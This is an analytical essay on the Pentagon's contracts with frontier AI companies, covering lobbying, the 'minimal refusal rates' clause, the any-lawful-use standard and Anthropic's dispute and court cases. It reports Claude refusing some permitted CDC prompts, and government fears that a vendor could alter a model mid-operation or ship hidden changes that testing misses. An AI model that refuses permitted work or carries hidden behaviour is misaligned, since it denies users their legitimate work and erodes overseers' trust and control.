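A small contract can lead to much bigger ones. Palantir's defence revenue was $15 million in 2011. By 2025 the Army alone had 75 contracts with the company, which it merged into the $10 billion agreement. A frontier company that expects similar growth may adapt its models to suit the Pentagon long before the revenue justifies it.

Access to classified systems gives a supplier an advantage that is hard for rivals to match. Officials have to approve a model before the military can use it on secret networks, and by early 2026 they had approved Claude and xAI's Grok. Approval takes time and paperwork. According to TBR, Palantir has a programme called FedStart that handles security compliance for other companies for a fee. Start-ups that win contracts can also end up depending on an established supplier. Saildrone, which makes unmanned boats, and Shield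 AI, which makes drone software, both rely on Palantir for important components. Toh and Ayoub worry that AI could replace the old concentration in the arms industry with a new one.

Companies may also want the government's goodwill because its decisions can affect the rest of their business. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic warns that the government's actions and attitudes could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The Pentagon is also among the listed risk factors, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (2026). Companies have legal reasons to list every danger they can think of in such documents, but this one had already come true. In June 2026 Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington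 to argue against an export control on its models, as Fortune (2026) reported. Losing permission to sell abroad could hurt Anthropic far more than losing a 0.15 percent customer, and the government's power to restrict those sales doesn't depend on how much the Pentagon buys.

Prestige is harder to measure. Military customers can make a company look trustworthy to banks and hospitals, but they can also repel engineers it wants to hire. Attitudes among executives have shifted. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said the "tides have turned" in the industry towards defence work, according to Tech Policy Press. Meta and Anduril are now developing a headset for soldiers.

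### Does defence research pull private research along?

Military money could also steer AI indirectly, by leading companies to spend more of their own money on research. It could instead reduce private research, for instance if governments hire the same scientists or pay for work companies would have done anyway. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) tests which effect is stronger, using data on industries in the wealthy countries of the OECD and on firms in France.

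The effect of public research money is hard to measure because governments choose which industries receive it. If they favour industries that are already booming, private research will rise alongside public research even if neither causes the other. Propping up struggling industries could instead hide a real benefit in the data. The economists therefore looked at changes in research funding that they could predict from defence spending. A country that rearms after a terrorist attack will spend more on aerospace research whether or not its aerospace companies were about to have a good year. If private research then rises more in the industries most exposed to defence money, that money is a likely cause. This method, which uses defence spending as an instrumental variable, works only if the military build-up doesn't affect private research in some other way. It may do so through large aircraft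 orders, which give companies their own reason to invest in research.

Moretti and colleagues (2025), in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*, found that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research in an industry or firm led to 5 to 6 percent more privately funded research. In an industry with $1 billion of public research and $2 billion of private research, another $100 million from the government would bring in $100 million to $120 million from companies. The extra research raised productivity. Private research also rose in the same industry in other countries, so a government that pays for military research may be helping its rivals' companies as well as its own. ITIF (2019), a technology policy think tank, reported a slightly lower figure of 4.3 percent for defence research.

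This is good evidence that defence money can enlarge a field of research, but it doesn't show that the private research has a military purpose. A 2002 Pentagon programme to speed up military decisions, which Toh and Ayoub mention as an example of the Pentagon's long history in Silicon Valley, led to Siri, the assistant on Apple's phones. The estimate also can't be applied to frontier AI, where public money is tiny compared with private money. If the government spent $1 billion on frontier research and companies spent $200 billion, the same percentages would imply that another $100 million from the government would bring in at least $10 billion from companies, which is hard to believe.

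### How companies influence the government

Traditional contractors still spend the most on lobbying, but the newcomers spend far more in proportion to their defence business. The table uses Toh and Ayoub's figures for 2025.

| Company | Defence revenue | Lobbying | Lobbying per $1,000 of defence revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | $76 billion | $11.7 million | $0.15 |
| RTX | $35 billion | $10.6 million | $0.30 |
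| Palantir | $903 million | $4.4 million | $4.87 |
| Anduril | $912 million | $1.7 million | $1.86 |

Palantir's lobbying had doubled since 2020 and Anduril's had tripled. Both companies also sell to civilian agencies, so some of this lobbying concerned other matters, and the last column overstates what they spent on winning military work. Anduril may also be copying traditional contractors, which win support by spreading their factories across many congressional districts. It is based in California but has opened plants in Mississippi and Georgia and announced others in Ohio and Rhode Island.

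The AI industry's election spending has focused more on regulation than on war. In August 2025 AI investors and companies set up Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). Its backers include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, an early investor in Anduril, and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. It opposes candidates "looking to slow down AI deployment". It is modeled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that spent heavily in 2024 against Senator Sherrod Brown and Representative Katie Porter, who both wanted stricter rules for that industry. A Congress afraid to regulate AI may also be reluctant to restrict its military use, but Toh and Ayoub don't show that this has happened.

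Some executives have joined the government or the armed forces. In 2025 the Army commissioned four as lieutenant colonels in a special Reserve unit. They were Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, and executives from Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up. They advise on the Army's AI strategy, but the Army says they take no part in its contracts with companies. That rule would stop an officer from choosing his own employer, but not from persuading the Army that it needs the kind of product his employer sells. Michael Obadal, a former Anduril director, became undersecretary of the Army, responsible for its buying strategy. He said he would give up his remaining Anduril stock and stay out of most decisions that affect the company's finances.

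Influence through expert advice is older. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it. Tech Inquiry, a group that tracks government contracts, notes that he also chaired the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology. The commission warned that the United States risked falling behind its rivals in AI, and in 2021 Congress wrote more than 100 of its recommendations into law with support from both parties. Most lobbyists achieve much less, but lawmakers already worried about China might have passed many of the same measures on the advice of generals.

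Companies have also campaigned to change how the Pentagon buys things. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reports that Sankar called for a "defense Reformation" and Anduril published 7,000 words of proposals. One target of such reforms is a law that makes contractors certify their costs when competition is too weak to keep prices down. When Congress passed it in 1962, it applied to contracts above $100,000, or roughly $1 million in today's money. The threshold is now $10 million, and companies that don't usually work with the military are exempt. Toh and Ayoub think this invites overcharging. They cite the spare-parts maker TransDigm, which avoided the requirement on 95 percent of its contracts between 2017 and 2019 and made $20.8 million in excess profits.

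Defence officials reply that the paperwork drives away the companies they most need. The Pentagon says the cost rules slow contracts down and wants to rely more on competition. Hegseth has called the pace of buying new weapons "unacceptably slow". Bowne (2023), a military lawyer, makes the argument most fully in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*. He writes that the armed forces paid to develop many earlier military technologies, but commercial companies pay for most AI and build it for civilians. The Pentagon therefore has to persuade them to sell to it.

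Bowne surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI companies and found that they generally considered the Pentagon an attractive customer but disliked its contracting process. They preferred quick awards, negotiable terms and room to change a product as they built it. Bowne recommends that the Pentagon make more use of other transaction agreements, flexible contracts for prototypes that avoid most of the standard federal purchasing rules. Anthropic's revenue makes his argument stronger now than when he wrote it, since a company that earns $16.8 billion in a quarter can easily do without a slow customer. The argument is weaker for exempting Palantir or Anduril from those rules, because they already want the Pentagon's business.

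## What the Pentagon's contracts ask frontier AI companies to build

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon hired Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI through the kind of flexible contract that Bowne had recommended. These contracts are better evidence than budgets of how the Pentagon tries to shape frontier models, because they describe the work as well as the price. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on more than 400 pages of contracts and amendments, obtained by suing the Pentagon under the Freedom of Information Act. The government blacked out many passages. Because The Intercept is openly hostile to the Trump administration and is suing OpenAI over copyright, its quotations from the documents are more reliable than its opinions about them.

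### Small commitments under large ceilings

All four contracts are other transaction agreements, for which officials write new terms for each project. According to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, this flexibility can attract companies that would otherwise avoid the military, but officials may learn less about a contractor's costs. If a prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can order it on a larger scale through another such agreement or a standard contract. The Pentagon committed over $18 billion through other transaction agreements in fiscal year 2024, up from $1.8 billion in 2016. It doesn't know how often the prototypes lead to production, because it doesn't systematically track the standard contracts that follow them.

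The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO (2025), announced in July 2025 that each of the four agreements had a ceiling of $200 million. It committed far less at the start. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists $1,999,998 for OpenAI, whose agreement began in June, and the same amount for Anthropic. EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025) reproduces a notice with the same figure for Google, and its *AIQ Phase Secures $200M Defense Agreement to Build Next-Gen AI Capabilities* (2025) gives that figure for an award whose date and number suggest that it was xAI's. The four initial commitments therefore total just under $8 million, or 1 percent of the combined ceilings. TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security* reports that OpenAI's revenue was running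 at $10 billion a year that June, a rate at which it earned as much as the Pentagon's initial commitment to it in less than two hours.

By the end of March 2026 the Pentagon had extended OpenAI's agreement by a year and raised its recorded value by one dollar. OpenAI had agreed a month earlier to put its models on classified networks, so either that deal brought in little money at first or the government recorded the money elsewhere. An agreement's ceiling is a poor guide to how much the government first commits. Under a smaller agreement in October 2025, US Cyber Command committed $3.5 million to OpenAI for training on an AI platform, according to HigherGov, more than the Pentagon first committed under the $200 million agreement.

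### How the Pentagon can influence a model

The Pentagon called its approach "commercial-first", meaning it would start from the companies' existing products. An official told Breaking Defense (2025) that OpenAI's work would go beyond the language models the military was using and produce prototypes of "agentic" workflows, in which software carries out a series of steps instead of answering one question at a time. All four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", with uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

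The agreements let the Pentagon give the companies benchmark datasets for military tasks. A benchmark is a set of test problems with known answers, and engineers tend to improve what they can measure. For example, a company that received 2,000 satellite photographs with analysts' correct descriptions could find out which vehicles its model confused and train it until it made fewer errors. The Pentagon could instead use such a dataset only to choose between finished models. The Intercept doesn't report that any of the companies trained a model on these datasets.

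Officials could also brief the companies on military missions and threats "to inform development / release of technologies". This goes further than telling a supplier how a customer will use its product. A company that learned of an urgent threat might develop a capability sooner than planned, or hold back a model that an enemy could exploit.

The Pentagon hoped that these exchanges would lead to "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for fields including intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. In such a process, soldiers or analysts try a model, engineers correct its failures, and the users try it again. The phrase covers both retraining the model itself and changing only its instructions and the software around it. Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that the terms have engineers "working in lockstep"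 with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. She also thinks that signing contracts to build "autonomous systems" casts doubt on the companies' later promises about autonomous weapons. Her suspicion is reasonable, but the term also covers systems that aren't weapons, such as driverless supply trucks.

An amendment to OpenAI's contract, dated 27 February 2026, places company engineers inside the military to help staff install and use OpenAI's models. The engineers can work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that run military operations. Working beside the users, they will learn what the military wants much faster than a contract officer could write it down. OpenAI also presents the engineers as a safeguard, because they can see how the military uses the models.

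The companies also agreed to advise the Pentagon. They would comment on its plans for adopting frontier AI, forecast what future models might do and take part in simulated crises. Google would also brief officials on adversaries' AI tactics. This gives suppliers a say in what the Pentagon decides it needs, including products they hope to sell.

The companies' advice covers the dangers of their own products. The contracts' rationale is that frontier companies know what is coming and can help the Pentagon avoid "strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that the companies' forecasts so far have offered little evidence and emphasised risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race. She would rather rely on independent assessments. The Pentagon could use both, but it has halved the office that oversees its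 operational testing, as Khlaaf pointed out in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks*.

### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

Companies train language models to refuse some requests, such as those for help planning an air strike. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a version of OpenAI's contract, numbered P00003, that would have required the company to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models". The document defines these as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates", but does not list the requests they should stop refusing.

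If OpenAI agreed to this, that would be unusually direct evidence of a military customer changing how a frontier model behaves. Khlaaf thinks the phrase probably refers to a model with few or no safeguards, but it could also mean a model that refuses fewer legitimate requests. An analyst might have good reason to ask for a summary of an intercepted plan to build a bomb, for example, and Anthropic had already advertised that Claude Gov refused less often when given classified material.

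The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. It also has a paper that OpenAI and the government signed on 6 February 2026, in which the company accepted a version with the same number. The Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document with the clause was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Days after that, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised the correct one, without giving a date.

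Nate Evans, an OpenAI spokesman, said that the Pentagon had proposed the language and removed it when OpenAI objected. A Pentagon spokesman said that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". The Pentagon's denial is narrower than Evans's, because a contract replaced by a later version might no longer count as active. The 27 February version has the same heading about mission models, but the government blacked out everything under it.

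By OpenAI's own account, the Pentagon asked for a model with minimal refusals. It is unclear whether OpenAI agreed, though the signed version of P00003, with that passage unredacted, would settle this. Nothing released so far shows that OpenAI built such a model.

### From a ban on military use to any lawful use

OpenAI's usage policy once banned "military and warfare" uses. TechRadar's *OpenAI is filling the gap left by Anthropic* reports that, according to some OpenAI employees, the Pentagon could still use the company's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud, where different policies applied. OpenAI dropped the ban in January 2024. It told The Washington Times (2025) at the time that it still forbade customers to harm people, develop weapons or spy on communications, but that some national security uses fitted its mission. In June 2025 it said the Pentagon would have to follow its usage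 policies under a new agreement. By February 2026 it was offering ChatGPT to Pentagon staff for "all lawful uses", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is giving the US military access to ChatGPT*.

The Pentagon had changed its demands shortly before. In a strategy memo dated 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He also wanted the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how reliably a model does what people intend.

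The memo also started seven projects. Agent Network would develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and Open Arsenal would turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Other projects concerned office work. Hegseth told officials to buy systems whose parts they could replace quickly. This is sensible engineering, but if the military can connect another company's model within days, it loses less when one supplier refuses.

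The case for the any-lawful-use standard is that elected governments, not companies, answer for what the armed forces do. A commander shouldn't have to find out during an operation that a supplier's lawyers disapprove of a lawful order. In its principles for national security work, published in July 2026, OpenAI argues that democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI, rather than "a small group of private actors". Khlaaf is far more critical of military AI, but she also objects to private corporations making wartime decisions that are a state's responsibility.

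The weakness of the "any lawful use" standard is that the law barely addresses some of the uses people fear most. Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Hegseth that no law stops the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war, and that the Pentagon regularly buys large commercial datasets containing Americans' personal data. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of government purchasing quoted in George Washington University's *The Pentagon's AI Contracts* (2026), says that contracts are increasingly setting the rules for military AI in place of laws and regulations, and questions whether they suit the task. The democratic argument for the standard is strong where legislators have made a decision, but otherwise the standard leaves the choice to the officials who want to use the system.

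### OpenAI's agreement and its limits

OpenAI agreed to the classified deployment on 27 February 2026, in a deal that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "definitely rushed". The Pentagon had just fallen out with Anthropic, which wanted the contract to forbid domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which OpenAI published the next day, set out three "red lines". The military would not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or to make high-stakes decisions automatically.

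The contract language that OpenAI published is looser than the red lines. It allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so loosening them later would make no difference. This matters because the president has since ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons. The published text gives the directive's date in its passage on testing but attaches no date to "Department policy", so OpenAI's interpretation is plausible but not certain.

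OpenAI's technical limit is firmer, because the company provides its models only through the cloud and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. It also keeps control of its "safety stack", which includes software that checks for forbidden uses. But a model in the cloud can still help officers choose targets. OpenAI's July principles don't rule out targeting or offensive operations, and they don't require a person to approve every action a system takes. People could instead decide in advance what kinds of target a weapon may attack, where and for how long. A weapon that chose its own targets within those limits could comply with the principles and still meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. However, Evans says the signed agreement forbids using OpenAI's technology to direct such weapons.

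The surveillance limit changed within days. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) saw a possible gap in the law, because AI can combine scattered facts about a person's movements, spending and web searches into a detailed picture of their life. On 2 March OpenAI published new language that bars "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with data the government buys. It said intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would need a separate agreement. As of the following day, the two sides had reportedly not signed the change, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026).

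The new wording addresses the objection about purchased data. It is less clear about information on Americans that the military collects while monitoring someone else, and it doesn't protect people in other countries, whom critics of imperial use worry about most. OpenAI says it could end the contract if it discovered a violation, but the government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section of the February amendment, so outsiders can't check how OpenAI would discover one.

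### Eight suppliers and a senator's questions

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from Google, OpenAI, SpaceX, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA and Reflection on its classified networks. It added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The War Department's release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, allows "lawful operational use" but gives no contract terms. The Pentagon said that having several suppliers would keep it from depending on any one of them, which is ordinary good practice for a buyer but also weakens any company that wants to set limits.

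Warren asked Hegseth in July for the full terms of all eight agreements. She asked whether the companies had agreed to the same language, whether any had received terms the Pentagon had denied to Anthropic, and whether OpenAI's contract had changed since February. She also asked whether the military used AI to select targets, how it checked the results, and why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model. The Pentagon's announcement had cited the number of users and prompts as evidence of success, and Warren pointed out that this measures only how much people use AI. She requested answers by 20 July, but no reply appears to be public, and a senator acting alone can't compel one.

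The released contracts resolve few of her questions. The Intercept is still waiting for Google's and xAI's classified agreements. It found no oversight section in the documents it has from those two companies, but the relevant ones may be missing.

### What the companies have delivered

The best-documented product is ChatGPT Mil, which the Pentagon added on 31 August 2026 to GenAI.mil, its portal for unclassified work. OpenAI had started building it about six months earlier. The company had to separate it from the commercial service, and the military's network agency and the NSA had to check its security. A former official says in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) that the NSA looks for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out. Officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon told Nextgov that they did not want to use the portal's models for combat. The Pentagon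 is testing other tools for that. Lopez reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that a version of Grok joined the portal at the same time.

OpenAI has its own reason to take part in office projects like this. It says in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* that taking part lets it "help shape the technical norms" for AI across the government. Norms it helped write might suit its products better than a rival's.

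According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". But Anthropic's models were also available through Palantir's software, so the report doesn't show that the 2025 agreement produced a targeting tool. The Intercept writes that the prototypes became the basis of the tools now on classified networks. Later amendments added more products to the list, but the government blacked out their descriptions.

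The documents show much more about what the Pentagon requested than about what the companies built. The Pentagon asked for prototypes across nearly all its activities and arranged several ways to influence the models behind them. What it is publicly known to have received is mainly adapted chatbots and access to models on secret networks. No public evidence shows that a company changed the pre-training of a frontier model to suit the military.

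### The reported request to pause cryptography research

The government has reportedly also tried to influence research that the companies were doing for themselves. In December 2026, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration then asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies complied.

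On 5 December, the day before VandeHei's article appeared, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI had published a joint statement that announced no pause. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and the companies had reported these to the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They said the public faced no immediate threat and the weaknesses did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. They planned to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027. Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that they also restricted access to the research. Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that on 8 December the NSA disputed the reports of a requested pause and said it was not slowing AI.

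If VandeHei's account is right, the government tried to redirect frontier research without a contract or a new law. Its influence can't have come from the NSA being a customer, since OpenAI's Pentagon agreement excludes the agency. VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime, though he approves of how the government and the companies handled the encryption problem.

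Keeping such findings away from thieves is a good reason to limit the work. The companies argue for continuing it because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to fix them. The NSA also breaks other countries' codes, so it could want a pause for a less public reason, to keep using weaknesses that nobody else has found. But it has since publicly urged organisations to move to encryption without these weaknesses, and did so sooner than the companies expected, which counts against that suspicion.

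## Anthropic's refusal and the government's response

Anthropic was already supplying AI for the Pentagon's classified work when it rejected the any-lawful-use standard in February 2026. In response, the government ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and declared the company a risk to national security. Two courts have since disagreed about whether that was legal, and the Pentagon has moved nearly all of its classified AI work to Anthropic's rivals.

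### Claude's military work before the dispute

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's lawsuit in San Francisco, recounts the relationship in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret clearance. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, the version adapted for national security, through Anthropic's partners. Military users had a looser usage policy than ordinary customers. By January 2026 that policy let them use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. The policy had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

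Claude has also been used in connection with "various military operations" since 2024, according to an appeals court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that American forces used it, through Palantir, in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and then in the bombing of Iran, which began on 28 February. It is unclear how much either operation depended on it. Anthropic can't easily find out, because it doesn't see the Pentagon's prompts and has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy. The two limits at the centre of the dispute were therefore promises in a contract, and Anthropic could not check whether the Pentagon kept them.

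This history makes Anthropic an unlikely ally for opponents of military AI. Khlaaf and her colleagues argue for keeping commercial models out of military systems, and their argument applies to the work Anthropic accepted as much as to the uses it refused. Anthropic's surveillance limit, like OpenAI's, protects only Americans. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has not claimed to be keeping AI out of war, and he wrote in his public refusal that the company had never objected to a particular military operation.

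### The talks and the ultimatum

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude's place on GenAI.mil, the portal for unclassified work. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. From 4 December until 4 March, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

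Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. He thought Claude was not reliable enough to run a lethal weapon by itself, given what a mistake could do. That objection could lapse as models improve. He also argued that AI allows surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. Better models would make these problems worse, so only new laws could fully address them. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the limits.

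The disagreement became public in January, when Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on how democracies use AI and Hegseth issued the memo that made the any-lawful-use standard mandatory. The two sides also disagreed over a military operation. Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in it while talking to one of the Pentagon's software suppliers. Press accounts linked this to the Venezuela raid, but the court record doesn't name the operation or show whether the executive doubted that the use was right or that Claude could do the job. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

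Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national security requires. On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

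### The federal ban and the two designations

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred a firm that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, as ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) recounts.

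Michael wrote a four-page risk assessment dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the designations the next day under two laws. Section 3252 of the military's code, from 2010, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Section 4713 of the public contracts code, from a 2018 law on supply-chain security, covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". The supply-chain risk label usually goes to companies with suspected ties to hostile governments, according to Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary purchasing rules.

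On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of the designations, Michael was still negotiating and emailed Amodei that "we are very close here". No agreement followed, and the company sued in San Francisco and Washington on 9 March. According to its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026), it did not receive the full determination under the 2018 law until ten days after it sued.

### Whether a supplier may set limits on a war

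The Pentagon relied on the democratic argument for the any-lawful-use standard, but it also feared giving a supplier a say in live operations. Once soldiers depend on a product, a supplier that can forbid one lawful use may later forbid another. Michael says that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. If 60 drones were approaching a base and the only workable defence was software that picks its own targets, an officer couldn't wait for Anthropic to answer. Anthropic may have meant the offer as a concession, but the company would still have decided whether the base could defend itself.

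Officials also worried that a restricted model might fail during an operation. This could happen without any interference from Anthropic, because a model trained to refuse some tasks may also refuse permitted ones. It happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Claude refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Government lawyers told Lin that AI models are too "enormous and opaque" to inspect like a piece of hardware, according to ABC News. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, also sides with the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that courts should take more seriously the uncertainty created when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses.

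Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but argues that a seller knows its product's weaknesses and may decline to sell it for a purpose it considers unsafe. A truck maker can refuse to certify its trucks for carrying explosives, and the army can buy a different truck. The Pentagon had operated under both limits for two years and has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The limits would therefore have changed little for the Pentagon at first. But armies also buy software for wars they haven't planned, so the Pentagon's current intentions didn't settle the dispute for either side.

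Michael's memo made the more serious accusation that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a battle. Anthropic's witnesses testified that the company cannot reach, change or shut down a model after the military has installed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version first. The government gave Lin no evidence to contradict them and stopped relying on the accusation. It argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes that testing would miss, but conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model. The risk of unexpected failure is therefore a good reason to test models thoroughly and keep a second supplier, but a weaker reason to single out Anthropic, unless the company's objections make it more likely than its rivals to tamper with its own product.

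### Lin's ruling of 27 August

Lin had temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it. She relied largely on what officials had written. Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", Hegseth had accused it of "arrogance", and Michael's memo listed its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons it had become a greater risk.

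The government replied that it would have reached the same assessment if Anthropic had refused without publicity. Lin didn't accept this. The Pentagon had raised no security concern about the limits until the press reported the dispute. Its lawyers now said they feared secret tampering whatever the contract allowed, and by that reasoning Anthropic would have received the same assessment even if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

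Her case for retaliation is stronger for the angry posts than for the ultimatum. Hegseth threatened the designation on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and offered to drop it if Anthropic signed. The dispute had been in the press for weeks by then, so he may have had the publicity in mind. But he may simply have been using the designation to win a negotiation, which could be an abuse of the law without being a punishment for speech.

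Lin held that Congress had aimed the 2010 law at covert acts such as planting malicious code, not at a company openly insisting on contract terms. That reading doesn't depend on Hegseth's motives. Hegseth also had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters to its committees named none. Lin also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by giving it no chance to answer the accusations first. The government conceded that no law authorised the order that contractors cut all ties with the company.

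Lin saw further signs that officials didn't fear sabotage, including Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. That threat contradicts the designation less than she suggests, since an army has most to fear from a supplier it can't do without. A fear of sabotage is harder to reconcile with Michael being close to a deal the day after the designation. In April the White House also discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity abilities. Lin's ruling struck down the designation under the 2010 law, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but it left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

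### The appeals court's ruling of 25 September

The Washington case concerned only the designation under the 2018 law, challenges to which go straight to the federal appeals court there. That court was more deferential to the government from the start, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model might not work as the government wanted and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

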